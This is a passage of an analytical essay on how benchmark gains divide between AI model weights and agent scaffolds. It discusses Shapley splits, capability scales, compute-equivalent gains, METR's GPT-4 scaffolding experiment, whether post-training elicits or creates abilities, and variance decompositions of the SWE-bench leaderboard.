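| Scaffold first | 12 | 33 | 0.63 | 1.37 |
| Model first | 20 | 25 | 0.82 | 1.19 |
| Average of both orders | 16 | 29 | 0.73 | 1.28 |

The interaction reverses on a third scale, relative change. The new scaffold raises the old model's score by 60% (from 20 to 32) and the new model's by 44% (from 45 to 65), so it helps the old model more. Some rescaling of the percentage scores would even remove the interaction from this table. But no rescaling that keeps scores in the same order can remove an interaction in which the new scaffold raises one model's score and lowers the other's, because the two changes will still have opposite signs.

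Averaging over the two orders is the Shapley rule, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The factors' shares always add up to the total gain and don't depend on which factor is changed first. With three factors, such as model, scaffold and inference budget, the tester averages over six orders.

But the rule settles the division by convention, and no two scores in the first table differ by 16 or 29 points. The 12 and the 20 have practical meanings. Users would have gained 12 points from the new scaffold if nobody had trained the new model. Users who now have both would lose 20 points if they went back to the old scaffold. Someone assessing the danger of old weights needs the 12, and averaging it with the 20 would mislead them.

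Splitting the variance gives another answer. *MedicalHarness* measures each model's average across scaffolds, each scaffold's average across models, and the remainder for each pair. In this table, the two models' averages differ by 29 points and the two scaffolds' by 16, as under the Shapley rule, and the remainder is 2 points in each cell. Because variance is calculated from squared differences, the model accounts for 76% of it, the scaffold for 23% and the interaction for little more than 1%. An interaction that makes up 8 points of a 45-point gain can therefore look negligible as a share of variance, and this could also happen in the shares researchers have measured on real leaderboards.

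How to treat the interaction depends on what the tester wants to know. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* counts it as a real difference when a buyer is choosing a complete system and as error when a researcher is ranking only the models.

### Common capability scales

Few benchmarks have results for every model, let alone for every model in several scaffolds. To compare models that took different tests, researchers place them all on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

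expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ turns logits back into a score between 0 and 1. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so it is fixed by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65.

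The formula has no term for the scaffold or the test date. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold and the computing used. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself in a consistent way, but the other results came from outside sources, which generally did not use the same scaffold for every model. Ho and colleagues left out the many specialised scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, partly because few people test a model in one of these scaffolds on any other benchmark. Where a model had scores under several settings, they took the highest.

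These are sensible choices for ranking models, but they count any remaining gain from scaffolds as capability of the weights. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rises by about 0.55 units a year. If every model were tested near its release, that figure would correspond to a + b. Retesting old models later in better scaffolds would lower the slope. In the invented example at the start, testing each model at release would give a slope of 1.2, while testing them all on one later date would give 0.7, although the weights are the same.

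The same issue affects estimates of progress in training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier capability rises by about 0.30 units a year when training compute is held constant. They converted this into a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, though their estimates for different model families ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold one. If 0.1 of those 0.30 units came from better scaffolds, their formula would give about a threefold fall instead.

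When a scaffold suits some models better than others, its effect can also be mistaken for a difference between the models. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Ho and colleagues took results like these as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for programming. That may well be right, but the scores alone cannot rule out that the test's scaffold suited Claude better.

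Epoch AI maintains an updated scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. Epoch AI uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and the company serving the model, in order to capture the upper end of the model's abilities. It combines results only for models with the same name and release date, which helps keep vintages apart. It does not separate a model's ability from the settings that produced its best score.

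A scaffold's gain in index points depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model that moves from 140 to 145 on the index should gain about 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 23 on ARC-AGI. The 0.63 logits that the old model gained from the new scaffold would equal about 8 index points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and about 3 on one with ARC-AGI's.

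A faster trend on these scales doesn't show what caused it either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends mainly to models that set a record when they came out. Three of its four measures showed faster progress, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as earlier ones. But developers had begun using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing per task within the same few months. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on such restricted conditions, and notes that it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. A smaller contribution from tools would also fit the result.

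To separate these sources, a scale needs both a term for the scaffold and data that connect the scaffolds to one another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* includes terms for the model, the scaffold and the pairing, all in logits. It warns that when parts of the data share no models or scaffolds, a statistical program can still produce estimates, but the comparison between those parts depends on the program's starting assumptions. If testers had run only the old model in the old scaffold and the new model in the new one, they would have only the 20% and 65% results, and any division of the 45-point difference between model and scaffold would fit them.

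## GPT-4 and the first estimates of gains after training

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. By April, AutoGPT, a program that had GPT-4 break a goal into sub-tasks and carry them out one by one, was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Nobody had yet measured how much such additions improved performance. Of two early studies that tried, one compared published results for many techniques with the effect of extra training compute, and the other tested several versions of GPT-4 with several scaffolds.

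### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques used after pre-training and sorts them into five kinds. The table gives an example of each, with the paper's estimates of its compute-equivalent gain and cost.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Cost of each use |
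|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | Searching over many possible actions and reflecting on failures | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
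| Solution choice | Generating 100 answers and submitting the one a trained verifier rates highest | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

These gains all come after pre-training, but the tools and data examples change the weights that produce the answers. The verifier is a separate model, so it leaves the original weights unchanged.

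Davidson and colleagues needed a common unit because ten points on one benchmark may represent much more progress than ten points on another. They define the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
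4. Divide C′ by C.

The definition assumes efficient training throughout, so that no cheaper training run would have reached the same score.

Their clearest calculation concerns a better verifier for maths problems. Earlier verifiers learned only from whether a solution's final answer was right, which rewarded faulty reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of the training solutions, and trained a verifier on those judgments. This raised the score by about 8 points. With the older kind of verifier, a model with roughly 200 times as much pre-training compute scored 72%, compared with 52% for the smaller one. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 20 points cost a factor of 200, and 8 points cost

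200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The better verifier therefore improved performance about as much as an eightfold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning it took about 0.001% of the compute used for pre-training, but people also had to label 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take over a thousand hours even at five seconds a step.

Most techniques had too few published results for such a calculation, so Davidson and colleagues usually looked for a small model that used the technique and beat a larger model without it. On one maths test, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and a verifier outscored a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier's gain was equivalent to at least a 26-fold increase in training compute.

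Most of the estimated gains were above 5x, and many were above 20x. Epoch AI's summary of the study, which has the same title, gives a headline range of 5x to 20x. The one-time setup typically took less than 1% of the training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The compute needed to produce each answer varied more. Some techniques didn't increase it, while others multiplied it by a hundred or more.

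Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied mostly on papers that introduced the techniques, whose authors had reason to choose tests that favored those techniques. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from step-by-step prompting with newer models and different tests, it fell from about 9 to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. The eighth gave a meaningless figure because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The newer tests involved less mathematics. The earlier models had also had too little training for their size, so a larger model gained less from its extra compute than it should have, and this made the prompt look more valuable.

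A compute-equivalent gain can be large because a technique helps a lot or because extra compute helps very little. One extreme case combined fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers with a vote among many answers. Using their straight-line method, Davidson and colleagues estimated its gain at 1,200,000 on a hard maths benchmark and 6 on an easier one. They considered some of these figures implausible. For many agent tasks, the measure is undefined. A model that cannot run commands will not set up a web server however much compute goes into its training, so there is no C′ to estimate.

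The gain can also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies improvements in pre-training, therefore replaces the single multiplier with a function, f(C). A new training method with compute C / f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If a method helps large models more than small ones, its measured multiplier will rise over the years because developers train larger models, even if nobody improves the method.

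### Why the gains cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the five figures in the table gives 20 × 9 × 10 × 26 × 10, or 468,000. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so if the gains multiplied, combining the five techniques would be worth more than five such steps. The actual gain was nowhere near that large.

The figures come from different benchmarks, and a calculator doesn't improve a model's translations. Even on a single benchmark, techniques often correct the same mistakes. If step-by-step reasoning already gets a problem right, adding a verifier can't improve the answer. Davidson and colleagues suspected strongly diminishing returns when techniques are combined, but found few studies that reported results for techniques both separately and together.

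AlphaCode's developers made six changes, one at a time, to a version of the 2022 programming system with a billion parameters, and its success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the changes together added 5.6 percentage points, about as much as the net gain, and three of the six lowered the score slightly. Some of the changes might have helped more in a different order.

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos, forecasters working with the AI risk assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate the effect of using several post-training techniques together. Their paper, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, took Davidson and colleagues' figures, added more techniques, and lowered most of the gains to suit an imagined average task. To account for overlap, they raised the gain from each additional technique to a power between 0 and 1. For example, they put the gain from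 showing a model a few solved examples at a factor of 26, and the gain from step-by-step prompting alone at a factor of 3. They guessed a power of 0.5 for the overlap, so the combined gain was 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45.

To combine the five kinds, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and discounted each one more heavily than the last:

total gain = G1 × G2^0.6 × G3^0.36 × G4^0.216 × G5^0.13

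The formula multiplies the category totals together, from largest to smallest, after raising each to an exponent. The first exponent is 1, and each later one is 0.6 times the one before. The latest totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula gives about 45,000, whereas plain multiplication would give about 860 million.

When applied to the techniques available at each date, the formula gave a total that grew about tenfold a year. This result depends heavily on the 0.6, which was a guess. With 0.3 the growth is about fourfold a year, and with 0.8 about fortyfold. The forecasters did not want readers to take the number too seriously. One of the few direct checks pointed towards less overlap than they had assumed. On a question-answering test, two agent scaffolds had estimated gains of 4 times and 400 times separately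 and about 1,850 times together, slightly more than the product of the separate gains. But all three figures were extrapolated from the same short comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Lifland and colleagues wanted to forecast the post-release gain, but they could not measure it directly from their data. The techniques had been tested on many different models, and newer techniques often used more computing per answer. Gains on a fixed model must also reach a limit. They doubted, for example, that anyone could get GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, to match GPT-4 at competitive programming. They concluded that the next step was to run experiments on fixed models and to forecast raw scores rather than compute equivalents. Lifland returned to the tenfold figure in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) and advised readers to take it "very lightly".

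### METR's experiment with GPT-4

Also in March 2024, METR published an experiment of the kind the forecasters wanted. METR had access to GPT-4's base model, meaning the weights after pre-training, and to the checkpoints that OpenAI released in March and June 2023. It left out the later GPT-4 Turbo because that model probably had a different base, so a difference in score could have come from better pre-training.

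METR assembled 195 moderately easy tasks in 12 families. They included repairing a faulty server, building a small website to a specification, solving programming puzzles, estimating unknown quantities, and answering hard science questions with a web browser. An agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed. Success rates had levelled off by that limit, so the budget was not restricting the agents' performance.

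The simplest scaffold gave the model a short prompt and let it run commands and Python code. The most elaborate added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. It also generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one a reward model rated highest. The reward model was a copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

| GPT-4 weights | Scaffold | Success rate |
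|---|---|---|
| Base model | Simple | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 checkpoint | Simple | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 checkpoint | More tools and a reward model | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's further training raised the success rate by about 25 percentage points, comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the elaborate scaffold. METR's own work, which it described as a nontrivial effort, added another 8 points. In logits, further training contributed about 2.1 and the scaffold about 0.4.

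The gain from the scaffold was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two success rates were independent, its 95% range would run from about zero to 16 points. The scaffold may therefore have added nothing, or more than half as much as OpenAI's training did. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's abilities dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. Two popular open-source scaffolds, including a version of AutoGPT, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

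METR listed reasons why its estimates might be too high. It had chosen tasks that it expected to separate these agents, and had kept some task families only after seeing an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo succeed at least once. The differences would shrink on a broader set, which would include tasks that every agent passes or every agent fails. METR had also spent only a day or two looking for a good prompt for the base model. Base models continue text and have no training in following instructions, so they can perform far below their ability when the prompt is poor. More effort would probably have raised the base model's 5% and reduced the gain credited to OpenAI's training.

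Other limitations suggest that METR may have underestimated the gains. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which offered limited methods, and it did not try several obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. The tasks also did not focus on dangerous abilities. OpenAI had probably already trained GPT-4 for ordinary tasks like these, so outsiders might find easier gains in areas OpenAI had neglected.

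### Which date is the vintage?

With the vintage set at the June 2023 checkpoint, only METR's 8 points count as a post-release gain, and the 25 points that came with new weights count as embodied progress. Even the 8 points need qualifying, because although the weights that chose the agent's actions stayed the same, the scaffold now contained a second set of trained weights, the reward model.

If the base model sets the vintage, all 33 points came from making better use of a model whose pre-training was finished. On this view, OpenAI's further training resembles Solow's example of chemical plants that cheaply fit new technology to old equipment.

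OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, between these two dates. It did some of the further training before that release and some between March and June. A customer who moved from the March checkpoint to the June one would have seen GPT-4 improve, but the March weights had not changed. METR did not run the March weights in the better scaffold, so its experiment does not measure the post-release gain for the GPT-4 that OpenAI first released.

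The released checkpoint is the right baseline for measuring a post-release gain. The base model matters more to someone asking what a developer could do next without another expensive pre-training run. In GPT-4's time, post-training used far less compute than pre-training. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, took about 0.3% as much compute as pre-training. Developers have since spent much more on this stage. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes GPT-5's lower total training compute, compared with GPT-4.5, to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. When post-training takes a large share of the budget, it is harder to regard it as a cheap improvement to an existing model.

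How models are dated also affects how much of their progress seems to come from pre-training. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that most of the improvements in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came in post-training. Those improvements fall within one vintage if models are dated by their base, but span several if they are dated by checkpoint.

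Developers replace models so often that researchers have little time to measure gains under either definition. Aaron Scher, who writes about AI risk, estimates that the field spends a little under a year on each base model and only a few months on each flagship checkpoint. Once a newer model is out, researchers have little reason to keep improving prompts and scaffolds for the old one.

### From prompt to weights

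Techniques can also move from the scaffold into the weights. In 2022, researchers found that large models did better on many problems if the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. This was disembodied progress, meaning a gain made without changing the weights. OpenAI later trained o1, released in September 2024, to reason step by step by fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning and then using reinforcement learning. As a result, o1 reasoned at length without being asked.

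Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applied the compute-equivalent gain to this change. It fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models, found the compute at which the curve matched o1's score, and divided that by the compute used for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The ratio was about 9 on a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models it examined had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

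Part of the gain came from training and part from the longer answers. To separate the two, Epoch AI used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with extended reasoning on or off using the same weights. Epoch AI assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. It compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first with the newer model's extended reasoning off, then with it on. Training and longer reasoning contributed about equally. Since these compute-equivalent gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain is about threefold from each.

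The split between training and longer reasoning is rough. Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 even with extended reasoning off, so the half attributed to training includes some of the effect of longer answers. A larger token budget would also have raised the share attributed to longer reasoning. And a model without the training might have gained little from the extra tokens, in which case part of the half attributed to longer reasoning depends on the weights and the inference budget together.

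Once a model has learned a technique in training, a prompt telling it to use that technique adds much less. This affects comparisons between models.

| | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 40% | 60% |
| New weights, trained to reason | 65% | 65% |

The new weights score 25 points higher than the old ones with the plain prompt, but only 5 points higher with the step-by-step prompt. A tester who used only the plain prompt would record a large advance in the weights, although the step-by-step prompt could already get 20 of those 25 points from the old weights.

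In a 2025 article, Epoch AI observed that many systems of cooperating agents relied on elaborate prompts, and predicted that here too developers would train models to work together instead.

But the gains from some scaffolds are hard to train into a model. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) put a small model in a scaffold, recorded everything the scaffolded model did, and trained a second model of the same size on the records. They began with bracket-matching and a box-pushing puzzle. The scaffold let the model search through possible solutions and go back when it made a mistake. The trained model never caught up with the scaffolded one, even with more examples, longer training or different record formats.

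The trained model caught up when Gai and colleagues made it larger. A model of the original size could also learn a simpler scaffold, which only deleted the last few symbols and tried again, at least on problems like those it was trained on. On arithmetic, a model that wrote out more steps matched a scaffolded model that wrote fewer.

Gai and colleagues prove that a transformer (the usual design for language models) with a fixed number of layers and only a short chain of written reasoning cannot always determine whether a route joins two distant points in a network. The proof assumes a widely believed but unproved conjecture about the limits of shallow computation. A simple search program can solve the problem with a model that can only detect whether one point connects directly to another, by calling the model repeatedly and keeping a list of the points reached.

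The same gap appeared with a real language model on competition maths. Qwen3-1.7B reached 43.6% in a scaffold that called it 85 times and merged the answers. After training on records of those runs, it levelled off near 36% when answering in one pass. Letting fine-tuning change more of the model added only 2.2 points, but switching to a model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. Moving the gain from a demanding scaffold into the weights may therefore require a new, larger base model, while the old model would still need the scaffold to get the full gain.

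### Does further training elicit abilities or create them?

When reinforcement learning raises a model's score, the base model may already have had the ability but shown it too unreliably for anyone to notice. This possibility affects how to interpret the 25 points in METR's experiment, and by 2026 researchers were testing it directly.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation as making behaviour more likely when the model could already produce it within a practical budget, and creation as bringing new behaviour within reach. They argue that the training method's name is not enough to tell which has happened. Fine-tuning on examples can introduce something new if the examples come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning may only make existing answers more common.

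The mathematics of a common form of reinforcement learning shows why. Developers often reward good answers but penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The best solution under both pressures is

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a wrong answer starts with a probability of 50% and the right one with 1%, the right answer becomes more likely once its reward is higher by more than β × ln 50, or about 3.9β. Performance can therefore jump even though the original model already gave the right answer some probability. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero.

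Language models give almost every possible text some tiny probability, so it doesn't help to ask whether a model could ever produce an answer. Li and Liu instead ask whether the base model produces it when given many more attempts. If it does, training has elicited the ability. Repeated attempts fail on some tasks because success depends on a long series of unlikely steps. For these tasks, search, tools or feedback on individual steps can help the model find new solutions, which reinforcement learning can then reinforce.

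Researchers usually run the test with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a base model solves a problem 2% of the time, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@64 is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. Training that raises the success rate to 40% improves pass@1 twentyfold, even though the base model could already solve the problem. Elicitation should raise pass@1 and leave pass@k nearly unchanged at large k, while creation should raise both.

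In some results, training only elicited capability the model already had. In *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 (success on a single attempt) by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 (success within 64 attempts) from 66.7% to 63.3%, because the trained model explored fewer kinds of solution. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found a likely mechanism. Training moved models towards the reasoning patterns that already worked most often, while the success rate of each pattern sometimes hardly changed.

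Other experiments found both effects. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a small model on maths and found that it both chose better strategies and carried them out better. Harder training problems encouraged the improvement in execution. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mostly taught a model to format its answers properly, but after 2,000 further steps its accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30% to 41%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from the middle of pre-training, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on a set of school maths problems.

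The evidence for creation should be strongest for agents, because each step in an attempt can build on what the last step found. To learn the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up the director and then the nationality, so repeated attempts limited to one search each will not work. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each. They trained two copies of a model on the same 200 problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation of expert solutions. They then gave the base model and both copies 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that needed two dependent searches. The base model solved 77 questions at least once, the copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and the copy trained by imitation solved 73.

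Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning created new abilities on these questions, but the numbers are small for that conclusion. The trained model solved five questions that the base model never solved and failed one that the base model had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The difference between the two training methods is more convincing, since the copy trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitator did not, and the imitator solved only one that the other copy did not.

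*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in an agent based on the model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. But elicitation alone could produce this pattern. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 40%, the trained model has a 64% chance of solving it in two attempts, while the base model has a 28% chance in sixteen. Testing whether training created new capability would require giving the base model many more attempts, to see whether it eventually caught up.

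METR's experiment cannot settle the question for GPT-4 because METR ran each task at most three times. A base model with a 5% success rate might have solved many more tasks if given 64 attempts at each. If so, a scaffold that made 64 attempts and could recognise a correct one would have obtained some of the 25 points from the base weights alone. The same improvement would count as disembodied if it came through that scaffold, but as embodied if it came through OpenAI's training.

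## The SWE-bench leaderboard: dividing scores between model and scaffold

METR compared a few agents built on one family of weights. Public leaderboards cover far more models and scaffolds, although nobody planned the combinations. Three papers from 2026 use the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard to work out how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, and their findings seem to conflict.

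SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Almost half come from one project, the web framework Django. For each task, an agent receives the project's code and a real report of a problem, and has to fix the problem by changing the code. A testing program then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. The resolve rate is the share of tasks whose tests pass. Code can pass the tests without being good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions that agents wrote between mid-2024 and late 2025.

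The SWE-bench team publishes which tasks each submitted run solved. The results form a table with a row for each run, a column for each task, and a 1 (solved) or 0 (not solved) in each cell. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page has a version with 134 systems and 67,000 results. Most rows can also be labelled with a model and a scaffold. The table begins to resemble a crossed design where one model appears in several scaffolds, or one scaffold with several models.

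### Bulut's model

Psychometricians have long used tables like this to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of exam questions. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, applied their methods to 166 runs submitted between October 2023 and September 2026. In slightly simplified notation, the equation is

logit of the chance that run a solves task j = μ(m) + γ(s) + δ(a) − b(j)

Here m is the run's model, s is its scaffold, and b(j) is the difficulty of task j. The model contributes μ to the run's ability, the scaffold contributes γ, and δ is the rest. If μ is 1, γ is 0.5, δ is −0.2 and b(j) is 0.3, the log-odds of success are 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 1 logit, or a 73% chance.

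Bulut treats μ (model), γ (scaffold) and δ (run) as random effects, which means assuming that each set of values comes from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimating that distribution's variance. The model's share is the variance of μ divided by the sum of the three variances.

The pair term, δ, includes the interaction between model and scaffold. It also includes luck, since a second run of the same agent would solve a slightly different set of tasks, and any differences not recorded in the labels, such as a larger number of attempts. Bulut removed dates from model names and version numbers from scaffold names because teams had written them inconsistently. Two checkpoints sold under one name therefore count as one model, and when a team improves its scaffold, much of the improvement ends up in δ.

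Bulut tested whether the pair term is needed by fitting the equation with and without it and comparing how probable each version made the observed results. The test statistic, twice the difference in log-likelihood, was 228 on the full table. It would rarely exceed 4 if there were no real pair variance. Strict additivity therefore fails, but not necessarily because models and scaffolds interact, since luck and hidden differences would also produce a high value. Both clearly matter here, because when Bulut predicted repeat submissions of a pairing from an earlier run, the 95% ranges contained the later run's ability only 58% of the time.

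### How the variance divides

Bulut ran the same analysis on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through the command line. Brackets show 95% intervals where Bulut calculated them.

| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 109 with one disclosed model | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 where models and scaffolds cross | 81% (54–93) | 14% (2–39) | 5% (2–14) |
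| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% (82–93) | 8% (4–14) | 4% (2–6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 where models and scaffolds cross | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The top row is the least reliable because 93 of the 111 models in the full SWE-bench table appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. Bulut counted each of the 34 runs with an undisclosed model as a separate model, which accounts for 34 of the 93. If a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, the results show only their combined ability, as when testers fill only two opposite cells of a four-cell table.

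The equation still divides the total in proportion to the estimated variances. If such a run is 2 logits better than average, the equation attributes about 1.06 logits to the model, 0.76 to the scaffold and 0.18 to the pairing of the two, whatever the true cause.

Bulut therefore repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one scaffold, or whose scaffold appeared with only one model, until no such runs remained. This left 35 runs, covering 10 models and 10 scaffolds. The scaffold's share fell from 38% to 14%, but mostly because the remaining models differed more from one another. The variance of the model effect μ rose from 1.66 to 5.11, while the variance of the scaffold effect γ fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the variance of μ had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold's share would have been 30%.

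A 14% share can still mean a large effect. A variance of 0.85 is a standard deviation of 0.92 logits, so a scaffold one standard deviation above average would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% to about 71%. But the estimate is very uncertain. With so few runs, Bulut could not rule out that scaffolds make no consistent difference (p = 0.11, on a test that tends to understate significance).

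Terminal-Bench gives more reliable numbers because more than half of its models appear in several scaffolds, most runs include five attempts at each task, and the benchmark's developers ran many models in one reference scaffold, Terminus 2. For 25 models, Bulut compared ability estimated from runs in other scaffolds with ability in Terminus 2 and found a correlation of 0.95.

Knowing the scaffold added little to predictions. Bulut's equation had an average error of 7.4 points in predicting the resolve rates of 36 SWE-bench runs whose model and scaffold had both appeared elsewhere but never together. Using the average score of the same model's other runs as the prediction gave an error of 7.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, the equation did slightly better than this average, with an error of 4.1 points against 4.9.

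### Why the three papers seem to disagree

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) used a similar equation without the pair term and concluded that the abilities of the model and the scaffold simply add. They fitted it to four programming benchmarks and measured how often it rated a randomly chosen success as likelier than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, and perfect prediction would score 1. On SWE-bench results held back from the fitting, the equation scored 0.939.

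This is a weak test of additivity. When Ge and colleagues replaced the sum of the two abilities with the larger of the two, the score was 0.937. Such predictions depend largely on task difficulty, so quite different assumptions about agents lead to nearly the same result. The data also offered few chances to detect interactions. In the combined analysis, 46 of 72 scaffolds occurred only once, and when a scaffold occurs once, any interaction can be counted as part of its estimated ability. On two of the four benchmarks, every model ran in the same scaffold.

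In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked directly for interactions between model and scaffold. They took pairs of models that had both run in the same two scaffolds and checked whether the gap between the scaffolds was the same for both models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a scaffold from the software company EPAM solved 95 more tasks than the open-source SWE-agent. With Claude Sonnet 4, it solved 51 more, so the interaction was 44 tasks. Of the nine such comparisons they could make, six showed a statistically significant interaction after correcting for multiple tests.

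In two of the six, the better scaffold depended on the model. EPAM's scaffold beat two others, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to both with GPT-4o. In Bulut's table, GPT-4o solved 26% of tasks in EPAM's scaffold and 38% to 39% in the other two.

One of the reversals, however, depends on which EPAM run is counted. EPAM submitted three runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Liu and colleagues used the average, 263. Their figures and Bulut's together imply that Agentless solved roughly 243 to 258 with the same model, so if only EPAM's weakest run had been counted, Agentless would have scored higher with both models. The significance tests do not account for variation between runs, because they resample tasks and treat each run's results as fixed.

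The three sets of results are compatible, because a test on 500 shared tasks can detect an interaction too small to make most predictions wrong. In the 35 crossed runs, the standard deviation is 2.3 logits for models, 0.9 for scaffolds and 0.6 for the pair term. The pairing can therefore easily reverse the order of two scaffolds, but rarely that of two models. In 15 comparisons of two models across two scaffolds, Bulut found only two reversals, both between models with similar scores.

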